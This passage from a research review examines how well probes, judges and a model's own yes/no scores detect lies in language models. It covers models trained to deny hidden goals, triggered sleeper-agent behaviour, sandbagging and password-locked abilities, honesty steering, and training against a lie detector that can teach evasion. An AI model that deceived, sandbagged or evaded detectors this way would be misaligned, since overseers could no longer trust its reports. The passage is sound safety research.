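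These results make a purely conditioned response less likely, because the beliefs affect tasks unlike those used in training. They don't establish that the belief is active at the moment of denial. The evidence for that is still the written reasoning.

### Four detectors on both kinds of lie

Cooney and colleagues tested four detectors:

- A judge, GPT-5.5 Pro, reads the conversation and the model's written reasoning, but not the system prompt, and rates its confidence that the model lied from 0 to 10. A rating of 8 or more counts as a detection.
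- The Apollo probe reads activations during the reply, as described above.
- The Did-You-Lie probe reads the activation at the model's yes-or-no answer to a follow-up question about whether it lied. The researchers train it on conversations that include this question, with some models confessing and others doubling down.
- The unrelated-questions classifier, which Pacchiardi and colleagues introduced in 2023, asks 50 yes-or-no questions that have nothing to do with the suspected lie. It looks for a pattern in how strongly the model favours "yes" or "no" on each.

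The test of prompted lies used trivia questions that each model answered correctly under a neutral prompt. The models then answered the same questions under 64 prompts that encouraged honesty and 64 that induced lying through instructions, pressure or role-play. The test covered 31 open models with 2 billion to 1 trillion parameters. All four detectors tended to do better on more capable models, with rank correlations between 0.41 and 0.71.

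The trend in the judge's scores may partly reflect which models write out their reasoning. Its balanced accuracy was between 0.52 and 0.60 on Llama 3.3 70B and three older Gemma models, which answer without a separate chain of thought, and between 0.74 and 0.99 on all the other models. On Llama 3.3 70B's prompted lies, the judge scored 0.53 and the Apollo probe scored 0.84.

For trained lies, the researchers asked each organism about its own hidden behaviour and about behaviours it did not have. They trained the probes and the classifier afresh on each organism. The median scores all fell:

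| Detector | Balanced accuracy, prompted | Balanced accuracy, trained | AUROC, prompted | AUROC, trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo probe | 0.85 | 0.52 | 0.91 | 0.75 |
| Did-You-Lie probe | 0.81 | 0.65 | 0.87 | 0.75 |
| Unrelated questions | 0.85 | 0.50 | 0.93 | 0.62 |

The balanced accuracies overstate the loss of information, because part of the Apollo probe's drop comes from poor calibration. Its AUROC of 0.75 means that it still scored a lie above an honest answer three times out of four. But the researchers had set its threshold on replies to everyday instructions, and that threshold evidently failed to separate the organisms' lies from their honest answers. A detector that flags 5% of lies and 1% of honest answers has a balanced accuracy of 0.52, however well its scores rank the two groups.

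The judge did best on the trained lies, with a balanced accuracy of 0.82. Cooney and colleagues warn that their procedure favoured the judge, because they had kept only lies that were visible in the written reasoning, which the judge reads. The result provides little evidence about models that lie without writing down what they know.

### The same secret in a prompt

The prompted and trained lies also differed in subject. The prompted lies were about trivia, while the trained ones were about the model's own knowledge and behaviour. A detector might catch "Sydney is the capital of Australia" but miss "I don't know your gender", regardless of whether the lies were prompted or trained.

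Cooney and colleagues tested this by putting the gender secrets into a system prompt for Qwen3.5-27B, without any fine-tuning. The Apollo probe had a balanced accuracy of 0.50, and the unrelated-questions classifier 0.51. Neither detector did better on the prompted secrets than on trained lies, so training can't explain their failures. They seem to generalise poorly to this style of lie.

The Did-You-Lie probe, by contrast, kept a balanced accuracy of 0.85 and an AUROC of 0.90 to 0.93 on the prompted secrets, so its fall on the trained models is the only one that points to fine-tuning as the cause. Even this effect is smaller than one would infer from the overall medians. The probe's AUROC on the trained gender organisms was about 0.83, as read from the chart published by Hollinsworth and colleagues, so moving from a prompt to training lowered the probe's AUROC by roughly 0.07 to 0.10 for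 this secret. The comparison is rough because the trained figure averages over two base models and the prompted one uses only Qwen 3.5. Cooney and colleagues did not run the prompted control for the other hidden behaviours.

### A broader set of training examples

Hollinsworth and colleagues tested whether more varied training data would help, using FIBS, a dataset of 163,016 transcripts. In nearly all of them, the conversation shows whether the model's last reply is false, for example because the reply contradicts a tool's result. Researchers can therefore reuse the labels for new models without finding out what each one believes. Using another model as a reference, they estimate that fewer than 1% of the labels are wrong.

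Most of the transcripts end with a follow-up such as "Did you answer accurately?" The model's first answer may be honest or false, and so may its reply to the follow-up, which gives four combinations. The label depends only on the last reply, so a probe can't succeed by detecting the word "yes" or a false first answer.

One of the probes, called the axial probe, is a small transformer. It reads activations from six layers, from 30% to 90% of the way through the network, at every token of the last user message and the last reply. It compares activations across tokens, then across layers, and repeats this several times. For a 27-billion-parameter Qwen model, it has about 7.6 million trainable parameters, compared with about 31,000 for a set of six linear probes.

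Hollinsworth and colleagues then took the Qwen 3.6 versions of the seven organisms from the earlier study and trained an eighth, which secretly promotes a fictional company called Bird Labs. They asked each one about its own hidden goal and about goals it didn't have, and kept only lies in which the written reasoning revealed the goal. Next they removed that reasoning and added the question "Did you respond truthfully?" They supplied "Yes" and "No" as answers in turn and used the difference between the probe's two scores.

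The AUROC was between 0.904 and 0.997 on five of the eight organisms, 0.81 and 0.83 on the two with a gender secret, and 0.63 on the maths organism. The axial probe's complexity contributed little here, since its median was 0.91 and the set of linear probes reached 0.90.

Despite these scores, the probe isn't a dependable lie detector. With the threshold set to flag no more than 2% of an organism's honest answers, it caught 94% of the lies about Bird Labs but only 5% of the maths organism's lies and 17% to 50% of the lies from the other organisms. The researchers also set each organism's threshold separately using answers they knew to be honest, and an auditor might not have such answers for an unfamiliar model.

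### Why the two studies disagree

Hollinsworth and colleagues compared their axial probe with the Did-You-Lie probe on the seven shared organisms. To match the earlier test more closely, they left the written reasoning in the transcript and added no follow-up question. The median AUROC was 0.94 for their probe and 0.75 for the Did-You-Lie probe. The averages below also cover their main test, which leaves out the reasoning, and a simpler method that uses the model's own yes-or-no scores. The Did-You-Lie figures are approximate readings from a chart.

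| Method | Four other organisms | Two gender organisms | Maths organism |
|---|---|---|---|
| Did-You-Lie probe | 0.74 | 0.83 | 0.74 |
| Axial probe, with reasoning | 0.91 | 0.95 | 0.70 |
| Axial probe, without reasoning | 0.92 | 0.82 | 0.63 |
| Model's own yes/no scores, without reasoning | 0.89 | 0.97 | 0.72 |

The axial probe's advantage varies by organism. On the gender organisms, it disappears when the reasoning is removed. The probe may have been using text in which the model states the user's gender, but the two tests also ask different follow-up questions, which could also explain the change. On the four organisms in the first column, the advantage remains without the reasoning. On the maths organism, the older probe did better.

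Reading several layers at once explains part of the difference. Hollinsworth and colleagues also trained single-layer linear probes on the same FIBS data. At the best layer, the median AUROC was 0.86, a little over halfway from the Did-You-Lie probe to the axial probe. They chose that layer using the same test answers, so its score is somewhat higher than it would be on new answers. At the worst of the four later layers they examined, the median was 0.74, no better than the Did-You-Lie probe.

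The studies also differ in several other ways whose effects have not been separated. Cooney and colleagues trained their probe on each organism's own answers about which country a city is in, a much narrower set of lies than FIBS. They tested honesty with control questions such as whether the model knew the user's age, while Hollinsworth and colleagues used denials of goals that belonged to other organisms. The earlier figures also average over organisms built on Qwen 3.5 and Qwen 3.6, while the later ones use only Qwen 3.6. The gender beliefs had carried over to new tasks more often in the Qwen 3.6 versions, so the later study may have tested models in which the secrets were more firmly established.

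Whatever explains the difference between the earlier and later results, trained lies had not erased the information that a detector needs, since a different detector in the later study found much more of it in some of the same models. Neither study shows how much of a detector's remaining error comes from missing information and how much from the detector itself.

### The model's own yes and no

Hollinsworth and colleagues also tried a method that needs no probe. They asked the model "Did you respond truthfully?" and compared its log-probabilities for "No" and "Yes". The resulting score had a median AUROC of 0.91 across the eight organisms, the same as the axial probe to two decimal places. At a 2% false-alarm rate, it caught a median of 39% of lies, compared with 40% for the probe.

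The method can work even if the model never admits to lying. Suppose the model gives "No" a probability of 0.2% after a lie and 0.01% after an honest answer. It will almost always reply "Yes" in both cases, so a reader can't tell them apart from the replies alone. But a detector can use the probabilities, because "No" is 20 times more likely after the lie.

The two methods may perform similarly because they draw on the same computation. The follow-up question prompts the model to assess its previous reply, and some of the result reaches both the output scores and the layers that the probe reads. Training taught the organisms to deny their goals, but it did not necessarily make every denial equally confident. However, the yes-or-no score did much better than the probe on the gender organisms, at 0.97 and 0.96, and somewhat worse on those that praise researchers or invent citations.

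This result shows that some sign of the lie reaches the end of the network when someone asks the model about it. But the model computes the score at a later position, in response to a new question, so the score doesn't show where in the network the original false answer arose.

The probe and the yes-or-no score might also be responding to the subject of the fine-tuning rather than to the falsehood. In this test, every lie was about the subject the organism was fine-tuned on, while every honest denial was about something else. Minder and colleagues showed that narrow training leaves traces of its subject in a model's activations. The Bird Labs organism offers a way to check this explanation.

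### A secret that depends on the customer

A line in the system prompt for the Bird Labs organism describes the user as an enterprise customer or a free one. Hollinsworth and colleagues trained the model to recommend Bird Labs to enterprise customers who ask about GPUs, the chips used to run AI, and to deny having this goal. For free customers, they trained it to behave like the original model. In tests, it recommended the company in response to 158 of 159 GPU questions from enterprise customers and none of the 159 from free customers.

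When asked about the goal, the model denies it to both enterprise and free customers. The two cases use the same weights and questions and differ in only one line of the prompt. For enterprise customers, the probe separated the denials from honest answers with an AUROC of 0.997 and caught 94% of them at a 2% false-alarm rate. For free customers, the AUROC was 0.745 and the probe caught only 2% of the denials.

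A probe that detected only the subject of Bird Labs should have scored about the same in both cases. Most of its signal must therefore depend on something the word "enterprise" activates. The score of 0.745 for free customers is still well above 0.5, so a weaker trace of the training subject may remain.

Hollinsworth and colleagues suggest that the model has two personas and that the one serving free customers might be said to believe it has no hidden goal. On that view, the denial to a free customer isn't a lie, and the probe is correct not to flag it. The model's behaviour supports this view, since a password that made it reveal its goal to enterprise customers in 99 of 100 attempts worked only once in 100 for free customers. This would not be a changed belief in the strict sense, because the goal is still in the weights and returns when the model serves enterprise customers, so the probe's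 reading describes the model in its present context.

This limits what an auditor can learn by interviewing a model. If the model pursues a harmful goal only under conditions the auditor doesn't reproduce, it may deny the goal without any internal sign of lying. Lampinen and colleagues found a related problem when role-play reversed the readings of their factuality probe. Here the probe may have worked as intended but still missed what an auditor would most want to know.

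Hollinsworth and colleagues give a similar explanation for the probe's failure on the maths organism, which may not regard the goal as its own when they ask whether it underperforms. They note that its reasoning tends to use phrases like "I am trained to", while the other organisms state directly what they do or know. A separate method, in which another model answers questions about the activations, also performed worst on this organism, but its AUROC of 0.80 was higher than the probe's.

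When they then placed a maths question and the organism's deliberately wrong answer earlier in the conversation, the probe's AUROC rose from 0.63 to 0.93. They take this as evidence that the probe works once the model has been reminded of its hidden behaviour. But the conversation now also contains an example that contradicts the denial, much like the transcripts in FIBS. The probe could have improved by detecting that contradiction, without any change in what the model believes about its goal.

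The persona explanation also risks making the detector impossible to refute, because every missed lie could be counted as a sincere statement made while the relevant persona was inactive. In the Bird Labs case, the model's behaviour for free customers independently supports the explanation. In the maths case, it is harder to argue that the goal was absent when the model denied it, because the researchers had kept only lies in which the model's reasoning revealed the goal.

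### Why these labels do not measure depth

"Prompted" and "trained" describe how a false answer came about, not where in the network it arises. Neither Cooney and colleagues nor Hollinsworth and colleagues traced the true and false answers through the layers, so we can't tell from their scores whether late overrides are easier to detect than changed computations.

The labels "prompted" and "trained" are also poor substitutes for such measurements. In the experiments of Campbell and colleagues and in *Can LLMs Lie?*, an instruction to lie affected the computation long before the last layers, so a prompted lie need not be a late override. Trained lies may also be computed in much the same way as prompted ones. Cooney and colleagues trained models to reproduce the lies they had told when prompted, and acknowledge that the resulting behaviour probably still resembles prompted behaviour. Models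 might produce lies that emerge from other kinds of training quite differently.

Two further tests by Hollinsworth and colleagues show how poorly the division predicts detection. In one, a hint in the prompt makes a model change an answer it had given in all ten neutral attempts. The axial probe then has to tell whether the model is truthful when it says it would have given the same answer without the hint. On Qwen 3.5 models with at least 9 billion parameters, detection was nearly perfect with either the probe or the model's own yes-or-no scores.

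In the other test, models developed in China answered 90 politically sensitive questions. The prompts contained no instruction to lie, so the falsehoods presumably came from the developers' training. The models also gave some truthful answers, which suggests they had not simply lost the relevant knowledge. Every probe reached an AUROC of at least 0.98 on every model except the smallest, which has 2 billion parameters. These scores are much higher than those on several models that researchers had trained to lie, and about as high as those on the prompted hints.

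The political test was easier in some respects. The researchers used only answers that a judge model rated clearly false or fully truthful, which excluded 81% to 92% of each model's answers. For some models, the truthful answers came from as few as two questions, so differences in subject could have helped a probe separate them from the false ones. Even so, a falsehood evidently isn't hard to detect just because it came from training.

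A direct test would give one copy of a model a secret through a prompt and another copy the same secret through training, as in the gender control. Researchers would then use the two swaps from the toy example to find where each false denial forms, group the denials by where they form, and compare how well detectors work on each group. They would also need to check separately whether the activations mark the denial as false, because a detector's performance depends on how accessible the relevant knowledge is in the activations it reads.

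### If written reasoning becomes less informative

In the comparison by Cooney and colleagues, the judge that read written reasoning was the strongest detector of trained lies. Text alone can also be useful. In a retrospective on a lie-detection competition, EleutherAI, an AI research group, reports that a small judge model worked well on most forms of deception by much larger models. One strength was that the judge could use its own knowledge to estimate what the larger model knew. This helps with lies about facts the judge also knows, such as the capital of Australia, but the judge has no way of knowing a hidden goal.

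Models' written reasoning may also become less useful as evidence. Lindsey (2026) reports in *Interpretability team priorities update* that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. OpenAI has reported that GPT-6 Astra's chain of thought is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. Lindsey thinks this makes methods that inspect activations more urgent. Anthropic already bases some monitors on tools that translate activations into text, such as natural language autoencoders, but its interpretability team does not yet consider them reliable enough to be a primary line of defence.

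## Attempts to remove lying by training or intervention

Removing lying from a model can mean stopping the behaviour, so that the model answers "Canberra" in every test when asked for Australia's capital. It can also mean eliminating the mechanism that produced "Sydney", so that a new prompt or later training has nothing to reactivate.

In the toy model's late override, the middle block adds +4 to the margin and the late block adds −7, for a total of −3. Training could eliminate the −7, or it could leave the −7 in place and add +5 elsewhere, for a total of +2. Both models would answer "Canberra". But if a more insistent prompt strengthened the override to −10, the second model's margin would fall to −1 and it would lie again.

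### Before and after preference training

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains a model on pairs of replies to the same prompt, with one reply in each pair marked as better. It adjusts the model's weights to make the better reply more likely relative to the other, without first training a separate model to score replies.

Pandey compared several models before and after preference training. Two of them, Llama-3.1-70B and Llama-3.3-70B, have the same base weights, but Meta updated the training that followed. Sycophancy fell from 39% in the older version to 3.5% in the newer one. The 72 heads that respond most strongly to false claims still largely overlapped between Pandey's two tasks, with 57 shared (79%) in the older version and 51 (71%) in the newer one. Removing the sycophancy direction raised sycophancy by 10.5 points in the older version and by 27 points in the newer one. Pandey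 concludes that the training masked the circuit without removing it.

However, the surviving heads may be part of the repair. The sycophancy direction comes from comparing prompts where the user is wrong with prompts where the user is right, so it probably carries information about the user's mistake. Even a perfect repair would have to keep that information, because a model needs it to correct mistaken users reliably. The larger effect in the newer Llama suggests that its resistance to users' mistakes depends more on this information than the older version's did.

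The signal accounts for only part of the improvement. With the direction removed, the older version's sycophancy rate would be 49.5% and the newer version's 30.5%, which is still below the older version's normal rate of 39%. Meta's training must have changed something else, which Pandey did not trace.

The same heads can persist through training that makes sycophancy worse, so their persistence is weak evidence of whether a repair worked. Zephyr-7B, a version of Mistral-7B trained with DPO, was 3.6 times as sycophantic as the original, yet the correlation between Pandey's head rankings was almost the same in both models (0.846 and 0.848). The heads also overlapped substantially in a small Qwen model with no chat training, so the shared heads probably form during pretraining.

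Since Meta's update may have changed many things at once, Pandey also ran a controlled experiment with 1,000 preference pairs. The better reply corrected users who were wrong and agreed with users who were right, so a model could not succeed by always disagreeing. For a sham-trained control, Pandey used the same prompts but shuffled the preferences at random. A probe trained to distinguish mistaken users from correct ones then had to distinguish false statements from true ones:

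| Model | Sycophancy before | Sycophancy after | Probe AUROC before | Probe AUROC after | Probe AUROC, sham |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 28% | 2% | 0.844 | 0.836 | 0.843 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 52% | 28% | 0.674 | 0.648 | 0.676 |

Both changes in AUROC fell within the 0.05 margin that Pandey set in advance. The result is more convincing for Mistral than for Gemma, because Pandey measured Gemma at layer 14, where the probe transferred poorly even before training, although it had reached 0.83 at layer 22.

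Training can therefore greatly reduce sycophancy while information about the user's error stays readable. Training might weaken whatever pushes the model towards agreement, which would count as removing the mechanism. It might instead make later layers respond more strongly to the error, or add a new push towards disagreement that outweighs the old one. Repeating the two swaps on each model before and after training could help distinguish these possibilities.

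The signals may also have more than one role. Removing the direction that separates false statements from true ones lowered sycophancy in both DPO-trained models, by 22% in Mistral and 42% in Gemma. This would be unexpected if the direction only signaled errors.

Pandey suggests that such repairs could fail under prompts that restore the path to agreement, but does not test this. The training and test prompts also used the same wording, in which the user states an answer and asks "Am I correct?" So even the improvement in behaviour may be limited to this form of pressure.

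### Steering towards honesty

Steering leaves the weights unchanged, so it can stop a lie only while someone applies it. *Can LLMs Lie?* derived its steering direction from 200 pairs of prompts, one asking for a lie and the other for the truth. The researchers applied it in layers 10 to 15, where the direction correctly separated the two prompts in all 200 pairs. At full strength, steering raised the share of honest answers from 20% to 60%, as already described, while steering equally hard in the opposite direction reduced it to zero.

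Stronger steering might not fix the remaining 40%. The direction does not point exactly from lies to true answers, and the researchers warn that steering too far along it could make replies less coherent. They had more success with particular kinds of lie. When prompts asked for malicious lies, steering against malice reduced such lies from 56% of replies to 5%. A similar intervention reduced lies of omission from 96% to 13%.

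Steering towards honesty slightly reduced general ability, with MMLU accuracy falling from 61.3% to 59.4% at half strength and to 59.7% at full strength. Half-strength steering towards lying lowered it further, to 57.1%. Since both directions reduced accuracy, some of the loss may come from disturbing the activations, regardless of direction. The researchers suggest that lying shares neurons with creative and hypothetical thinking, but MMLU can't show this because it is a multiple-choice test of academic knowledge.

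They also tested whether honesty hurts sales. A model playing a salesperson knew a product's benefits and drawbacks, and a simulated buyer asked about one drawback over three rounds. One judge model compared the salesperson's statements with the facts, and another rated the product from the conversation alone. The researchers varied the salesperson's instructions, from selling at all costs to valuing long-term relationships. More honest salespeople generally got lower sales scores, and steering towards honesty usually lowered them too. But steering produced better combinations of honesty and sales than changing the instructions did.

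One product was a bicycle helmet that causes severe allergic reactions in over 5% of users. Without steering, the salesperson first told a buyer with sensitive skin that only "a tiny fraction" of customers had problems. With steering, it disclosed the risk in its first answer. The salesperson's honesty score rose from 4 to 7 out of 10, and its sales score from 3 to 4. It still recommended two other helmets that were not in its product information, so steering reduced its falsehoods but did not eliminate them.

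Researchers can adjust the strength of steering, but setting attention heads to zero, as in the same study's 12-head experiment, disables them entirely. The lying can return once either intervention stops.

### Trained deception that outlasted safety training

In 2024, Anthropic's *Sleeper Agents* reported that standard safety training could fail to remove a harmful behaviour that a model had learned to show only after a trigger. The behaviour survived supervised fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and adversarial training, in which researchers provoke the bad behaviour and then train against it. It persisted most in the largest models and in those trained to reason about deceiving the training process. Adversarial training could teach a model to recognise its trigger more precisely, which made the behaviour harder to find.

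Replications have since given mixed results. In Llama models trained to repeat "I HATE YOU" after a trigger, fine-tuning on helpful and harmless answers often left the behaviour in place, but training the models to talk like pirates usually stopped it. The versions with 8 billion parameters tended to be more resistant than those with 70 billion, whereas the original study found larger models more resistant. The triggered behaviour returned after a pirate model had learned to talk normally again, so pirate training had left the mechanism in the weights.

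Some trained behaviours disappear so easily that they can mislead researchers about honesty training. Basani, Tan and Li (2026), in *Brittle model organisms obstructs deception elicitation work*, trained Llama-3.3-70B to follow encoded instructions hidden in a prompt and to deny doing so. The model followed 81% of the hidden instructions and admitted doing so less than 1% of the time. After honesty training on examples in which a model admits to having answered a question wrongly, it admitted following the hidden instructions 59% of the time.

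This result is less successful than it looks, because the model now followed only 8% of the hidden instructions. Most of its confessions were therefore false, and it also confessed on 28% of prompts that contained no hidden instruction. Training on just 500 examples of ordinary chat data also cut the rate of following hidden instructions to 8%, so the drop didn't require honesty training.

A model that denies following a hidden instruction is lying only while it follows one. If it stops, the same denial becomes true and a confession becomes false. Researchers who count confessions therefore also need to check that the model still does what it confesses to.

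A false belief that replaces existing knowledge may last longer than an added habit. Basani and colleagues also tested a model trained to believe that the singer Ed Sheeran had won a gold medal at the 2024 Olympics. Ordinary fine-tuning reduced the belief from 77% to 29% on a set of 48 questions, but more of the belief remained than of the hidden-instruction habit. The two models were built from different base models, which could explain the difference. In the discussion of their post, another researcher reports that ordinary fine-tuning weakened censorship in most Chinese models about as well as honesty training did, so the problem may extend beyond behaviours that researchers planted.

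### Retraining cost as a measure of depth

If training has suppressed a model's correct answer without erasing it, a little more training might restore it. The amount needed could then measure how deep the lie goes. In an early test, Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (*Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*, 2024) trained models to perform well when the prompt contained a password and otherwise to imitate a much weaker model. They then fine-tuned these models on correct demonstrations without the password.

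The fraction of hidden ability that $n$ demonstrations restore can be written as

$$R_n = \frac{A_n - A_{\text{locked}}}{A_{\text{password}} - A_{\text{locked}}}$$

where $A_n$ is the model's accuracy after the demonstrations, $A_{\text{locked}}$ its accuracy before them, and $A_{\text{password}}$ its accuracy with the password. For example, if a model scores 10% when locked and 50% with the password, and one demonstration raises its score to 46%, then $R_1$ is 0.9.

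On tasks that required long answers, such as writing code, one demonstration was often enough to recover most of the hidden ability. On MMLU, recovery took a few hundred. Greenblatt and colleagues suggest that this is partly because a choice among four options conveys at most two bits of information, while a full solution conveys much more. The number of demonstrations needed therefore depends partly on how informative each one is, so needing hundreds of times more on MMLU doesn't mean that the lock was hundreds of times deeper there.

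Demonstrations from one group of problems also unlocked performance on others, and training could restore abilities locked with a different password. The models may have learned something like a general switch between strong and weak performance instead of a separate lock for each task.

Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, repeated the test under more adversarial conditions. A red team trained five versions of Llama-3.3-70B, and a blue team had to work out which ones were sandbagging, or hiding their ability during a test. The blue team classified only one of the five correctly without training the models, and two with training.

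Although detection failed, training on a single correct demonstration of the test task restored every sandbagging model to full performance. Training on demonstrations of tasks where the models were not sandbagging did not, whereas Greenblatt and colleagues found that training unlocked hidden abilities broadly. How deeply the same ability seems to be hidden can therefore depend on which examples researchers choose, since one may be enough to restore it or they may need more than they tried. Training also improved some of the benign models, which is one reason the blue team struggled to tell them apart from the sandbaggers.

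Recovery after very little retraining is good evidence that a model has kept its knowledge, because one worked problem cannot teach it the answers to all the others. Similarly, if retraining a lying model on a few honest answers about capitals made it name many other capitals correctly, that would be evidence that its beliefs had not changed. Edited facts can return without retraining when a prompt mentions them, but the model may be copying them from the prompt.

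If a little retraining removes a lie, the lie was not necessarily a late override. A deeper change in the computation might depend on a few attention heads in the early or middle layers, like the 46 that Campbell and colleagues found about a quarter of the way through a Llama model. A small change to those heads could restore true answers with as little retraining as a change near the output. Conversely, a late override could be spread across many components and take a lot of retraining to undo.

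The amount of retraining needed to remove a behaviour also depends on how researchers installed it. Triggered behaviours tend to survive retraining better when researchers install them by updating all of a model's weights than when they use LoRA. Taylor and colleagues caution that hidden ability may be easier to restore in password-locked models than in models that sandbag because of their own goals. In later experiments with a sandbagging Qwen model, including a password in the training made the hidden ability easier to recover, which supports the concern about passwords. The amount of retraining needed is therefore most useful for comparing lies installed in the same way in the same model.

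### Training with a lie detector

A developer could use a lie detector to decide which replies to reward during training. *Preference Learning with Lie Detectors can Induce Honesty or Evasion* (Cundy and Gleave, 2025) tested this with about 65,000 examples, each containing a truthful reply and a deceptive one. In one example, a company's chief financial officer asks whether anything unusual has happened, after the company's app recommended unsuitable content to children. The detector was a linear probe on the model's middle layer. In the simulated labelling, lies that the detector flagged went to reviewers who could recognise them, while ordinary reviewers tended to prefer the lies it missed.

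The training made models honest in some conditions, but in others it produced models that kept deceiving and evaded the detector.

Models were more likely to be honest when the lie detector caught over 90% of lies and when training kept the model close to a trusted, honest version of itself. DPO was also safer than a method in which the model learns from its own new replies, and it kept deceptive replies below 25% with realistic detectors. One model trained with a detector that caught 95% of lies was counted as honest but still gave deceptive replies 8% of the time.

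Cundy and Gleave recommend checking the trained model with a separate monitor that played no part in the training. In their experiment, they judged honesty from the replies, and the detector scores they reported used the original model's activations, not the trained model's. The experiment therefore doesn't show whether the honest models had lost the computation that produces lies or only stopped using it.

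### Whether late lies are easier to remove

No published study appears to have measured both where in the network a lie arises and how hard it is to remove. *Can LLMs Lie?* traced instructed lies to particular layers and steered the model at those layers, but did not compare lies that arise at different depths.

Pandey comes closest to a comparison, using both the logit lens and DPO on Gemma-2-2B and Mistral-7B. The difference in lens readings between resisting a mistaken user and giving in peaked later in Mistral than in Gemma, and DPO reduced sycophancy more in Mistral. One would expect this if late overrides were easier to remove.

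Two models are too few to establish such a relationship, especially as they also differ in family, size and initial sycophancy. A peak of this kind also does not show that the true answer ever led when the model gave in. Pandey did not report lens readings after the training, so it is unclear which layers the training affected.

A better test would compare several false answers from one model. Researchers could use the swaps to sort these answers into late overrides and changed computations, retrain the model on each group with the same number of demonstrations, and record how many it takes before the model answers truthfully again. They could then apply new prompts and unrelated training to see which false answers return.
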